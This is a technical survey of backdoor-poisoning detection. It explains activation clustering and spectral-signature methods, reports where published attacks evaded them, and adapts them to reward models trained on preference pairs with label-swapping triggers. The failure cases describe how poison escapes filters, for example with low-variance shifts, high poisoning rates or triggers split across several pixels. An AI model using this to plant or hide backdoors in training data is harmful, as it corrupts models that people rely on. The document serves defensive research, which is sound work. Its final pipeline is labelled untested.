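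| Dataset | Training set poisoned | Target class poisoned | Attack success | Poisoned images that clustering flagged | AUROC of fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.963 |
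| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 0.545 |

The X-ray result at 1% is encouraging because k-means found a group that made up less than 4% of its class. In the last row, the backdoor worked almost every time, yet clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs.

The 35% limit probably explains this. At 10% poisoning, half the target class was poisoned, so a correct split would have produced two equal clusters and the rule would have flagged neither. Tamang did not inspect the clusters, so k-means may also have failed to separate the images. With ten equal classes, a poisoned group reaches 35% of its target class when about 5.4% of the whole training set is poisoned, so the 5% test was already close to the limit. If the target class starts with half the data, the poisoned group reaches 35% at about 27% poisoning.

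The limit also seems to cause false alarms. On clean CIFAR-10 data, three of the five runs flagged nothing, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, or 3.5% and 3.0% of the set. Tamang does not explain why. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so these counts equal 34.6% and 30.0% of one class. In each of the two runs, one clean class may have split unevenly enough for its smaller cluster to fall below 35%, as two of Chen and colleagues' clean classes would have. A lower limit would remove some of these alarms but miss attacks that poison a larger share of a class.

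Fusion did not clearly help. On the X-rays, the fused score beat the spectral score alone, but Tamang doesn't claim that it beat clustering alone. The two can be compared because a yes-or-no flag also has an AUROC, which is the average of the share of poisoned images flagged and the share of clean images passed. On the X-rays at 10% poisoning, where clustering flagged no clean images, its AUROC works out to 0.998, against 0.996 for the fused score. Requiring both detectors to agree was worse in the one run that Tamang describes in detail. It cut the share of poisoned images found from 100% to 61.7%, and there were no false alarms for it to remove.

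### What the user has to assume

Activation clustering requires the training data with the poisoned examples still in it, so an auditor who has only downloaded a model cannot use the method.

Activation clustering also requires data with discrete classes, because it compares examples that share a label. A reward model has no classes, so its user must first find another way to group the examples.

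Poisoned examples must be a minority of the target class, not just of the whole dataset. The CIFAR-10 failure occurred even though 90% of the training set was clean. The method may also fail when the poisoned share of the class is very small. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Tamang tested a target class with less than 3.7% poison.

Finally, k=2 allows only one poisoned cluster per class. Chen and colleagues' poisoned examples from several source digits did fall into one cluster, but they all carried the same kind of trigger. Two unrelated triggers could form two groups, and two clusters then can't separate both from the clean examples. Raising k to 3 provides a cluster for each group, but a clean class would then tend to split into thirds, and a 35% size limit would flag most or all of it.

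## Spectral signatures, step by step

The spectral method uses the same activations as activation clustering, but it scores each example instead of splitting each class into two groups. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) proposed it for image classifiers. Like clustering, it requires the suspect training data but no trusted clean examples. The user must also set an upper limit on how many examples an attacker could have poisoned.

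### The procedure

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Take the activations of one class at a late layer and subtract their average.
3. Find v, the direction in which these centred activations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection on v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones.
6. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

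The direction v is the top right singular vector of the centred activations. Picture a table with one row per example and one column per activation. For any direction, each row has a projection, which is how far that example lies from the class average in that direction. The top right singular vector is the direction that makes the sum of the squared projections as large as possible. It is also the first principal component in PCA. If a is an example's centred activations and v has length 1, then:

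score = (a · v)²

Suppose a class has four examples with two activations each, and after centring they are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The squared projections add up to 18 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so v is (1, 0) and the scores are 9, 9, 0 and 0. Squaring is necessary because v and −v describe the same direction, so the sign of a projection is arbitrary.

This procedure does not test whether a class is poisoned. If a CIFAR-10 user suspects 250 poisoned images, the procedure removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean.

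### Why poisoning changes the main direction

Let ε again be the poisoned share of a class. Write Δ for the shift, the vector from the average of the clean activations to the average of the poisoned ones, and d for its length. The average of the whole class lies on the line between the two group averages, at a distance εd from the clean one and (1 − ε)d from the poisoned one. Weighting the squares of these distances by the sizes of the groups gives the variance that poisoning adds along Δ:

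(1 − ε)(εd)² + ε((1 − ε)d)² = ε(1 − ε)d²

The same expression appeared in the k-means calculation, because both methods depend on how much of a class's variance comes from the gap between the groups. For all directions at once, the covariance matrix of the class is:

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

A covariance matrix gives the variance in every direction. The last term adds variance along Δ and none at right angles to it. Poisoning leaves a usable spectral signature if this term is large enough to turn v towards Δ.

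Suppose the clean activations in a class have a variance of 4 along their largest natural direction and 1 along Δ, which is perpendicular to it. Suppose also that 5% of the class is poisoned and that the poisoned group has the same spread as the clean one. A shift of length 4 adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76 to the variance along Δ, for a total of 1.76. This is less than 4, so v is the natural direction, the poisoned examples have ordinary scores, and the method misses them. A shift of length 12 adds 6.84, for a total of 7.84. Now v points along Δ, the average score is about 131 for poisoned examples and 1.4 for clean ones, and the method succeeds. The direction of v switches to Δ at a shift length of about 7.9.

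In the missed case, the groups are easy to separate along Δ. The shift is four times the clean standard deviation in that direction, so if both groups are bell-shaped, a cut halfway between them would misplace only about 2% of each. The method fails because it projects the data onto a different direction. A smaller poisoning rate has the same effect as a shorter shift. With 1% of the class poisoned, a shift of length 12 adds only 1.43 to the variance along Δ, and the natural direction again has more variance.

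Tran and colleagues prove a general condition. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, the method can separate them when:

d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Under this condition, there is a cutoff with less than a share ε of the clean examples above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples below it. This version applies to whole populations. The version for finite samples replaces the 6 with 10 and requires enough examples. The paper calls the choice of constants somewhat arbitrary.

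The proof first shows that v must point roughly along Δ. The variance along v is at least as large as the variance along Δ, so it is at least ε(1 − ε)d². Spread within the groups accounts for at most σ² of the variance along v, and the rest must come from the gap between them. When the condition holds, v and Δ are at most about 35 degrees apart. The proof then uses Chebyshev's inequality, which says that at most σ²/t² of any group lies farther than t from its average. For t = σ/√ε, that limit is ε. With the constant 6, the group averages are at least 2σ/√ε apart along v, which is roughly enough to separate the bulk of one group from the bulk of the other.

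The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example, σ² is 4, so the guarantee requires a shift of about 22, or 28 with the finite-sample constant, but a shift of 12 was enough. Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, and real activations are usually less extreme.

A clean minority, such as photographs of one unusual breed of dog, would add the same variance as the poisoned examples if it made up 5% of the class and lay at the same distance. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that without assumptions about the structure of the data, no method can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. The paper proposes assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and derives a detector with guarantees from that assumption. Someone therefore still has to check whether an example with a high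 spectral score is poisoned.

### The original image experiments

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, a standard type of image classifier. They took images of one class, added a small mark (a single pixel, an X or an L), labelled them as another class and put them in the training set. They tried 18 such backdoors, each with both 250 and 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% and 10% of the 5,000 clean images in the target class.

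With 500 poisoned images, the method removed all of them in 11 of the 18 runs and never left more than 7. With 250, it removed all of them in 9 runs and left 57 in the worst run. The retrained networks gave triggered images the attacker's label at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a network trained on clean data did. Their accuracy on clean images was between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for the network trained on clean data.

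In the twelve runs with 250 poisoned images where the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered images, the method missed at most one poisoned image per run. In the six runs where the backdoor worked less often, it missed between 1 and 57. The method relies on the network having learned the trigger well, so a partly learned backdoor is harder to find.

One experiment, with cars labelled as cats, illustrates the derivation on real activations. The poisoned images moved the average of the cat class by 7.3 units. If there were 500 of them, as in Tran and colleagues' plots, the shift between the clean and poisoned averages was about 81 units and added a variance of about 539. The largest natural variance among the clean cats was about 207. After poisoning, the published singular values correspond to a variance of 645 in the top direction and 193 in the next, so the former top direction had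 apparently dropped to second. The general condition would have required a shift of about 117.

The method did not work on the raw pixels, where natural variation obscured the mark. Measuring the overall size of the activations or their projection on a random direction was not enough either. Tran and colleagues report results for the second-to-last block of the network because the method removed the most poisoned images there on average. Several other late layers also worked, but a user who doesn't know which images are poisoned can't choose the best layer this way.

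More natural variance within a class should make poison harder to find. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged the cat and dog classes into a "pets" class and poisoned it with car images. The method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

### Failures on other image attacks

Later tests were much less favourable. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) repeated the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, with trucks labelled as deer. Spectral signatures removed 471 of 500 poisoned images, 103 of 250 and none of 125. In the 125-image case, the attack succeeded on 83% of triggered images after retraining, up from 63% without any defence. Most of that rise is probably variation between training runs, since removing fewer than 200 clean images barely changes the poisoned share of the class and each setting had only one run.

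The outcome also depended on which classes the attacker chose. Across ten pairs of source and target class, the method removed between 195 and 491 of 500 poisoned images. With 125 poisoned images, it removed 94 for one pair and at most 15 for each of the others.

A high poisoning rate and a strong backdoor don't guarantee detection either. When the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image, 500 poisoned images produced a backdoor that worked 97.5% of the time, and the method removed only 19 of them. Hayase and colleagues' version of clustering found only 151 of the 500, even with the more heavily poisoned cluster identified for it.

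In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the method on larger images from ImageNet and on German traffic signs. For ImageNet they used ten pairs of classes, with 800 clean images and 400 poisoned ones in each target class. They removed the 15% of examples with the highest scores, following Tran and colleagues' rule for a suspected poisoning rate of 10%. This caught between 0 and 174 of the 400 poisoned images (at most 44%). For three pairs of traffic signs, it caught 105, 23 and 215 of 800 poisoned images (at most 27%). The retrained networks still misclassified 55% to 97% of triggered ImageNet images and 76% to 94% of triggered signs.

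Part of this failure comes from the 15% limit. An ImageNet target class had 1,200 images, so the user removed 180, and even a perfect score could have caught only 45% of the poison. In the best case, 174 of those 180 images were poisoned, so the score worked almost perfectly and the user removed too few images. The limit was even tighter for the traffic signs. A class would have to contain more than 5,300 images for a 15% cut to remove all 800 poisoned ones, but the sign classes averaged about 820 clean images.

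In other cases the score itself failed. For two of the ten ImageNet pairs, the method caught fewer poisoned images than the roughly 60 that choosing 180 images at random would have caught, and for one of those pairs it caught none. The method therefore works only if the poison lies along the top direction and the suspected poisoning rate is close to the true one.

### Whitening with a robust covariance

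Hayase and colleagues trace most of the failures to the problem in the worked example with a shift of length 4. The poisoned examples differ from the clean ones in a direction where clean activations vary little, so the natural variation in other directions hides them. Their remedy, SPECTRE, whitens the data by rescaling the activations so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction.

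In the example, whitening halves all distances along the largest natural direction, which reduces the variance there from 4 to 1, and leaves distances along Δ unchanged. The total variance along Δ is still 1.76, which is now the largest in the class, so Δ becomes the top direction and the shift of length 4 that the original method missed is visible.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean examples, but the user doesn't know which examples are clean. The covariance of the whole class can't replace it because it includes the variance that the poison added. Rescaling by it reduces the 1.76 to 1 as well, so no direction stands out. The user can then judge an example only by its overall distance from the centre.

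A robust estimator avoids this problem by estimating the covariance of the majority of the data. It fits a bell-shaped distribution, discards points that are too extreme for it, and repeats until few such points remain. The method's guarantee assumes that the clean activations follow a bell-shaped distribution and that there are enough of them. The number required grows as the square of the number of dimensions. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 activations per image but only 5,000 clean images per class, so they had to reduce the dimensions first.

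The full SPECTRE procedure for one class is as follows.

1. Centre the activations and keep only the k directions with the most variance.
2. Estimate the average and covariance of the clean examples robustly, and whiten all the examples with them.
3. Score each whitened example z with a formula that gives more weight to directions with more variance.
4. Remove the highest scorers, again 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned examples, and retrain.

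The formula in the third step is the quantum entropy (QUE) score:

score = zᵀQz / trace(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I) / (‖S‖ − 1))

Here S is the covariance of the whitened examples, ‖S‖ is its largest variance, and I is the identity matrix, which has a variance of 1 in every direction. Setting α to 0 weights all directions equally, so the score is the squared distance from the centre divided by k. A very large α puts essentially all the weight on the top direction, as in the original method. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which gives the top direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with a variance of 1.

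The QUE score's compromise is useful because poisoned examples can spread out in several directions. In the single-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, the top direction after whitening was 36 degrees from the true shift. Scoring by that direction alone left 118 poisoned images in the training set, while the QUE score left none.

The choice of k matters even more. If k is too small, the reduction may discard the direction that contains the signature, and if it is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE missed all the poison in at least one attack. Hayase and colleagues instead try many values and keep the one with the highest average QUE score. This removed 98% of the poison on average and 87% in the worst case. They find the target class the same way, by comparing each class's highest average score. This identified the right class in every experiment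 where the backdoor worked more than a third of the time.

The table compares the original method with SPECTRE and with a version of SPECTRE that whitens with the ordinary covariance. The "corner patches" attack is a clean-label attack in which the attacker also distorts the images so that the network learns to rely on the patches.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by original method | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed by SPECTRE |
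|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.4% | 103 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Wave pattern | 250 | 96.1% | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Wave pattern | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Corner patches | 500 | 88.1% | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Corner patches | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 250 | 250 |
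| Corner patches | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Robust whitening helps most when few images are poisoned, which is the hardest case for the original method. The corner-patch results also show that spectral scores can detect clean-label attacks, which the retraining rule for clusters misses.

A filter doesn't have to catch every poisoned image to disable a backdoor. In the single-pixel attack, 31 poisoned images produced a backdoor that worked only 7.5% of the time, so missing that many would do little harm. Other backdoors may need fewer examples. Even the smallest number of poisoned pairs that Rando and Tramèr tried was enough to corrupt a reward model, so no one yet knows how many poisoned pairs a filter can safely miss in preference data.

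SPECTRE also fails against some attacks. When all 125 poisoned images used the same trigger pixel, it removed at least 118 of them for each of the ten pairs of classes. When the attacker divided the images among three different pixels, it removed none for two pairs and only one image for a third pair. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the clean and poisoned activations before the layer they examined. Users also still have to supply the suspected poisoning rate.

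### Later variants

Other repairs still look for a main direction, but in a different place. Wang and colleagues remove the directions that account for 95% of the variance in a class and search for a pattern in what remains. This is nearly the opposite of the original method, and it fits the finding that poison often lies in directions with little variance. Across three kinds of attack, their method found 95% to 99% of the poisoned images. It wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of clean images on ImageNet and 12% to 13% on traffic signs. It also needs some clean test images for centring.

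A simpler change is to use several singular vectors instead of one. In the worked example with a shift of length 4, Δ is the direction with the second-largest variance, so adding the squared projections on the top two vectors would give poisoned examples an average score of about 19 and clean ones about 5. The scores would now reflect the shift, though the two groups would still overlap. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) uses up to five vectors on a model of program code, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) also looks for better settings for such models.

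The 2018 score is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without handing over their data, and flags examples whose scores are well above average. Tamang ranks the scores within each class because raw scores from different classes aren't comparable. The spectral part of Tamang's method flags the top 10% of each class, even when the class is clean.

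Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, gave what they describe as the first theoretical justification for robust covariance defences, under simplified assumptions. They also found that filtering can fail slowly. On images of handwritten characters, with 3% of participants malicious, the attack's success rate approached 100% over 12,000 rounds under every existing defence they tested. A little poison got through in each round, and the model gradually learned the backdoor. SPECTRE only delayed this. An organisation that keeps training a model on newly filtered data could face the same problem, even if its filter does well in a single test.

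*GradSentry* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models, uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient describes how a training example would change the model's weights. The method takes one example's gradient at the output layer, computes its largest singular values and measures how evenly they are spread. The score ranges from near 0 when one value dominates to near 1 when the values are evenly spread. Because each score depends on only one example's gradient, the user doesn't have to sort the examples into classes first.

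## Running both methods on a model that has no classes

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both start by sorting the training examples by class, but preference data has no classes. Anyone who runs either method on a reward model must first decide which activations to compare, and some of the obvious choices cancel out the trigger's effect.

Work on other models without classes helps only a little. *Backdoor Attack and Defense for Deep Regression* (Li, Kesidis and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that prices financial derivatives. Its defence searches near the training examples for inputs where the network's error peaks. Measuring that error requires the correct output, which slower numerical methods can supply for the price of a derivative but nothing can supply for the score of a chat response. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), which deals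 with images, gives two reasons why classifier defences fail on models that output a number: an attacker can aim for infinitely many values, and the backdoor depends on the activations of all the neurons in a layer. A reversal is harder still in one respect, because it has no target value.

For models that write code, *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes activation clustering without sorting by class. Doing the same with preference data would put responses on every subject into one group, and the clusters would probably divide them by subject.

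### A constructed example

This example uses invented numbers, not measurements, to show what each possible grouping keeps and loses. Suppose a reward model has only three activations for each response, (q, t, qt). The quality q is +1 for a good response and −1 for a bad one. The trigger coordinate t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Their product qt is the interaction that a reversal needs. The head's weights are (1, 0, −2), so:

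reward = q − 2qt = q(1 − 2t)

Without the trigger, a good response scores 1 and a bad one −1. With the trigger, the scores swap.

In a clean pair, the chosen response is (1, 0, 0) and the rejected one is (−1, 0, 0). In a poisoned pair, the prompt contains the trigger and the attacker has swapped the labels, so the chosen response is the bad one, (−1, 1, −1), and the rejected response is the good one, (1, 1, 1). The model fits clean and poisoned pairs equally well because it scores the chosen response 1 and the rejected response −1 in both.

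Real datasets also contain clean pairs whose annotator picked the worse response by mistake. The table shows the same three pairs under each way of arranging the data.

| What the detector compares | Clean pair | Honest mistake | Poisoned pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Rejected response | (−1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Chosen minus rejected | (2, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, −2) |
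| Absolute difference | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Higher-scored minus lower-scored | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (−2, 0, −2) |
| Average of the two responses | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

### Chosen and rejected responses as two groups

The easiest substitute for classes is to treat all chosen responses as one class and all rejected responses as another. In the example, this keeps the trigger coordinate, and poisoned chosen responses differ from clean ones by (−2, 1, −1). The difference in quality alone is little help, because honest labeling mistakes also produce it.

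*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) plotted language models' activations for real chosen and rejected responses and found that the two groups mostly overlap, although their centres are clearly different. Shuffling the labels made the centres coincide, so the difference comes from the preferences. The difference was less pronounced on HH, the dataset behind the SUDO models, which fits with HH's noisier labels. A reward model may separate the groups better than these ordinary language models did, because its training pushes their scores apart.

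Grouping by label also leaves each group with only a small share of poison. In Tamang's single-target attack, poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10 meant that poisoned images made up a third of the target class. A swapped preference pair puts one poisoned response in the chosen group and one in the rejected group, so the poisoned share of each group equals the poisoning rate, which is 0.5% for the weakest SUDO models. By the same rough calculation as for image classes, k-means would separate the poison at that rate only if it lay about 11 standard deviations from the clean responses, compared with 2.7 at a poisoning rate of 10%.

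### Bins of reward

Binning responses by score groups examples with similar outputs, which is closer to what a class does. In the example, the high-scoring bin contains good responses without the trigger, (1, 0, 0), and bad responses with it, (−1, 1, −1). Honest mistakes cause no confusion because binning doesn't use the annotators' labels. Within a narrow bin, all responses have nearly the same projection on the head's weight vector, so any separation must come from other directions.

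Training depends only on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so the model may score every response to one prompt five points higher than every response to another. Binning by raw score may then group responses by the kind of prompt rather than by their quality. Subtracting each prompt's average score before binning avoids this.

Using fewer bins gives each one more examples but mixes responses with quite different scores. HH has about 42,500 harmlessness pairs, or 85,000 responses. Ten bins would hold 8,500 responses each, and at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 42 of those would be poisoned. That is very few for k-means, and 8,500 examples are also few for estimating the covariance matrix over 4,096 activations that SPECTRE's whitening requires.

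### Differences within a pair

Subtracting the rejected response's activations from the chosen one's removes much of what the two have in common, including the topic of the prompt. Rando and Tramèr put the trigger in the prompt, so both responses share it too. In the example, the trigger coordinate is 1 for both responses in a poisoned pair and cancels when they are subtracted. The difference is (2, 0, 0) for clean pairs and (−2, 0, −2) for poisoned pairs.

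Those two points are far apart, mostly because of the swapped label. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, of which 700 are correctly labelled, 250 are mislabelled by accident and 50 are poisoned. The accidental mistakes are at (−2, 0, 0), closer to the poisoned pairs than to the correctly labelled ones, so k-means puts all 300 mistaken and poisoned pairs in one cluster, only a sixth of which is poisoned. A dataset with the same mistakes and no poison would split in much the same way, so the user can't tell from the split whether there is a backdoor.

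One remedy is to ignore the labels and subtract the lower-scored response from the higher-scored one. If the model hasn't memorised the honest mistakes, it still prefers the better response in those pairs, so they return to (2, 0, 0) with the rest of the clean data. The poisoned pairs stay at (−2, 0, −2) because the model has learned to reverse them.

Taking absolute values also removes the honest mistakes, but it discards more information. Clean pairs become (2, 0, 0) and poisoned pairs become (2, 0, 2), so they differ only in the interaction, the last coordinate. At a layer where the network represents quality and the trigger but has not yet combined them, that coordinate is 0 for every response, and the two kinds of pair look identical. This also happens when each neuron mixes quality and the trigger only by adding them, because the subtraction removes the trigger's contribution from every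 neuron.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* used absolute differences to test the SUDO model. A classifier trained on them did little better than guessing on HH pairs, but much better on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA result suggests that some interaction had already formed at the layer tested and that the more varied HH conversations made it harder to detect. K-means would have a harder task than this classifier because it has no labelled examples of triggered pairs to learn from.

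A non-linear step before the subtraction can make the result depend on the trigger again. Suppose a feature equals q + t when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The gap between a good and a bad response is then 1 without the trigger and 2 with it, even though the original activations contained no interaction. A sparse autoencoder applies this kind of step to every token, which may partly explain why differences appeared in its features but not in the raw activations.

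Unlike the difference, the average of the two responses keeps the trigger and drops the quality and the interaction. In the example, it is (0, 0, 0) for every clean pair and (0, 1, 0) for a poisoned one. The average also keeps the topic and everything else about the prompt, which in real data will often vary far more than the trigger does. Together, the average and the difference preserve all the information in the pair.

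When the trigger is inside a response, as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the auditor should instead use the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The trigger appears only in the chosen response, so the difference keeps it while removing the prompt's topic. An auditor who doesn't know where the trigger might be has another reason to try both options.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) compared detection on single responses with detection on the differences between paired responses, using a reward model for generated images. The poisoned pairs had correct labels, but the attacker had altered each chosen image so that its embedding, the list of numbers an encoder produces for it, resembled that of a different image. The detector measured how far an embedding lay from the clean average, allowing for the normal spread in each direction. Its AUROC was 0.808 on the chosen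 image's embedding and 0.529 on the difference between the two images' embeddings. With scores from a reward model trained on clean data, the AUROC was 0.657 for the chosen image's score and 0.670 for the gap between the two images' scores.

The difference probably did worse because subtracting the rejected image's embedding added that image's own variation to the measurement. A shared prompt can't explain the result, because the embeddings described only the images. Even the method with the better figure found only 6.4% of the poisoned pairs at a threshold that flagged 1% of clean ones, and some of its success may have come from differences between the image generators that produced the poisoned and clean images.

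### Choosing a layer

The trigger's presence and the reversal may be easiest to detect in different layers. For image classifiers, Chen and colleagues had good reason to use the last hidden layer, where a poisoned stop sign still resembled a stop sign. The last layer of a reward model only has to support a single score, so training doesn't require it to distinguish a bad response with the trigger from a good response without it. A layer could therefore be too late for detection, as well as too early.

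*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) gives some idea of where reward models form their preferences. Nadaf multiplied the last token's activations at each layer by the head's weight vector, as if the network ended there, and recorded how far through the network the score gap between the better and worse response first reached half its final size. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which has 32 layers, this happened about 90% of the way through (around layer 29). In ArmoRM, a model of similar size that combines 19 objectives, the averages for different kinds of pair ranged from 64% to 78%, with wide variation between pairs.

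These depths are probably late estimates, because an earlier layer may represent a preference in a direction that the head doesn't read. Nadaf also swapped individual components' activations between the two responses and measured the effect on the score. On a helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, the first two layers had the largest effects, while the last three contributed most to the score directly. On a correctness pair, attention components in the middle of the network had the largest effects. He tested only one pair of each kind, but the results are enough to rule out choosing a layer just because it contributes most to the score.

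Early layers may register a trigger word clearly, because it is a surface feature, but a detector there has to pick it out from a lot of harmless variation in style. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons that track a response's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the prompt, and found most of them in the early layers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, likewise found that formatting features are concentrated in shallow layers.

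None of these models had a planted backdoor, so the layer at which a reversal forms is still unknown. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested its backdoor detector at layer 12. It also compared layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 and found earlier layers slightly better, but only for detecting paraphrases. Someone with the SUDO model could find the layer directly by repeating Nadaf's calculation with and without the trigger and checking where the preference gap changes sign. Until then, recording several layers is safer than relying on one.

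### Choosing a token position

The two usual choices are the last response token and the average over all response tokens. The average excludes the prompt, so a trigger in the prompt can change it only through its effect on the response tokens.

Whether averaging helps depends on how many tokens carry that effect. If every response token carries it, averaging makes the signal clearer by cancelling out noise. If only the last of 200 tokens does, averaging divides the signal by 200 but divides independent noise by only about 14.

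The end of the prompt is another good place to collect activations. By then the model has processed the whole prompt, including any trigger, but none of the response. The activations are the same for both responses, so each pair needs only one set, and the responses' length and style add no variation. These activations can't show the reversal, though, because the model hasn't yet processed either response.

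Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tried something similar on a chat model from SPY Lab's 2024 competition. They recorded the activations at every layer as the model began its answer and applied PCA. The first two principal components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when 313 of 939 prompts were triggered, but not when 10 of 636 were. The formula for a spectral signature predicts this kind of failure, because the same shift adds about 14 times less variance when the triggered share is so small. The direction that separated harmful prompts from benign ones didn't separate triggered from untriggered prompts, so sorting the data by harmfulness can't replace finding the trigger.

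### Removing topic and length

Prompts vary in topic far more than images vary within a class, and this topic variation can determine the main direction. If the constructed example had a topic coordinate equal to 0 for half the prompts and 3 for the other half, that coordinate would have a variance of 2.25. With 5% of the pairs poisoned, the trigger coordinate has a variance of only 0.05, so a prompt's spectral score would depend almost entirely on its topic.

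Centring by prompt, the obvious correction, fails when the trigger is in the prompt. It subtracts the average of all responses to a prompt from each of them. With two responses per prompt, this leaves plus or minus half their difference, so the trigger coordinate cancels as before. Centring by topic is safer. The user groups the prompts by subject, preferably with a text-embedding model that never trained on the suspect data, and subtracts each subject's average. This removes the topic and keeps the trigger, unless the attacker poisoned nearly all the prompts on a subject. If the attacker poisoned a smaller but still sizeable share of them, grouping helps because the poisoned pairs are more concentrated within the subject than in the whole dataset. For example, 212 poisoned pairs make up 0.5% of HH's harmlessness data, but 21% of a subject with 1,000 pairs if they all fall within it.

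Subtraction doesn't remove the effect of length, because the two responses in a pair usually differ in length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduces length to a yes-or-no property of the pair, whether the chosen response is longer. Someone using a detector could split the pairs the same way and analyse each group separately, but each analysis would have only half the examples.

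The alternative is to remove length from the activations themselves. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models, using the last layer's activations at the last token. They took correct answers to school mathematics questions, averaging 171 words, and had a language model expand them to an average of 477. The average difference in activations between the long and short versions, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then removed that direction from each response's activations h:

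h_new = h − (p · h)p

This reduced the effect of length on the reward models' choices without making the models less accurate. The same technique worked for expressions of uncertainty and for the position of an answer in a list, but not for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) or for the writing styles of particular language models. The technique will therefore leave some unwanted variation in place.

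Fein and colleagues wanted fairer scores and didn't test whether the projection makes poisoned data easier to find. It could make the data harder to find. If the shift between clean and poisoned examples lies at 30 degrees to p, the projection halves the length of that shift. The user should calculate p from separate pairs written for the purpose, as Fein and colleagues did, and not from the suspect data. If the poisoned responses in the suspect data are longer than the clean ones, a direction fitted to that data would contain part of the backdoor's signature, and the projection would remove that part.

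### A procedure for a preference dataset

The procedure below combines these choices for someone who has the training pairs and can train a reward model on them. The full sequence is based on reasoning and has not been tested, and some steps have stronger evidence than others.

1. Start with a known case. Use Rando and Tramèr's public code to train a reward model on HH with a known trigger in 0.5% or 1% of the pairs, and run the remaining steps on it to check that they find those pairs. The code and the backdoor are tested, but their use as a control for these detectors is reasoned.

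2. Train a reward model on all the suspect pairs, so that it learns any backdoor they contain. This is tested on image classifiers and on the SUDO models.

3. Record activations at the end of the prompt and at the last token of each response, at four layers spread from a quarter of the way through the network to the top. For 42,500 pairs and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 4 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The choice of layers and positions is reasoned.

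4. Make two tables for each layer. One holds the activations at the end of the prompt, which should show the trigger's presence. The other holds the higher-scored response minus the lower-scored one, which should show the reversal or a trigger inside a response. This step is reasoned from the constructed example.

5. Subtract topic averages from the prompt table and project length out of the difference table. The projection is tested on reward models, but only for correcting scores. Centring by topic is reasoned.

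6. Reduce each table to about ten dimensions and run k-means with two clusters. Separately, calculate spectral scores, preferably with SPECTRE's whitening. Both methods are tested on image classifiers, and clustering also on one small text classifier. Applying them to these tables is reasoned. The size limit for a suspicious cluster should match the highest plausible poisoning rate, such as 10%, because the poison no longer concentrates in one class as it does in image attacks.

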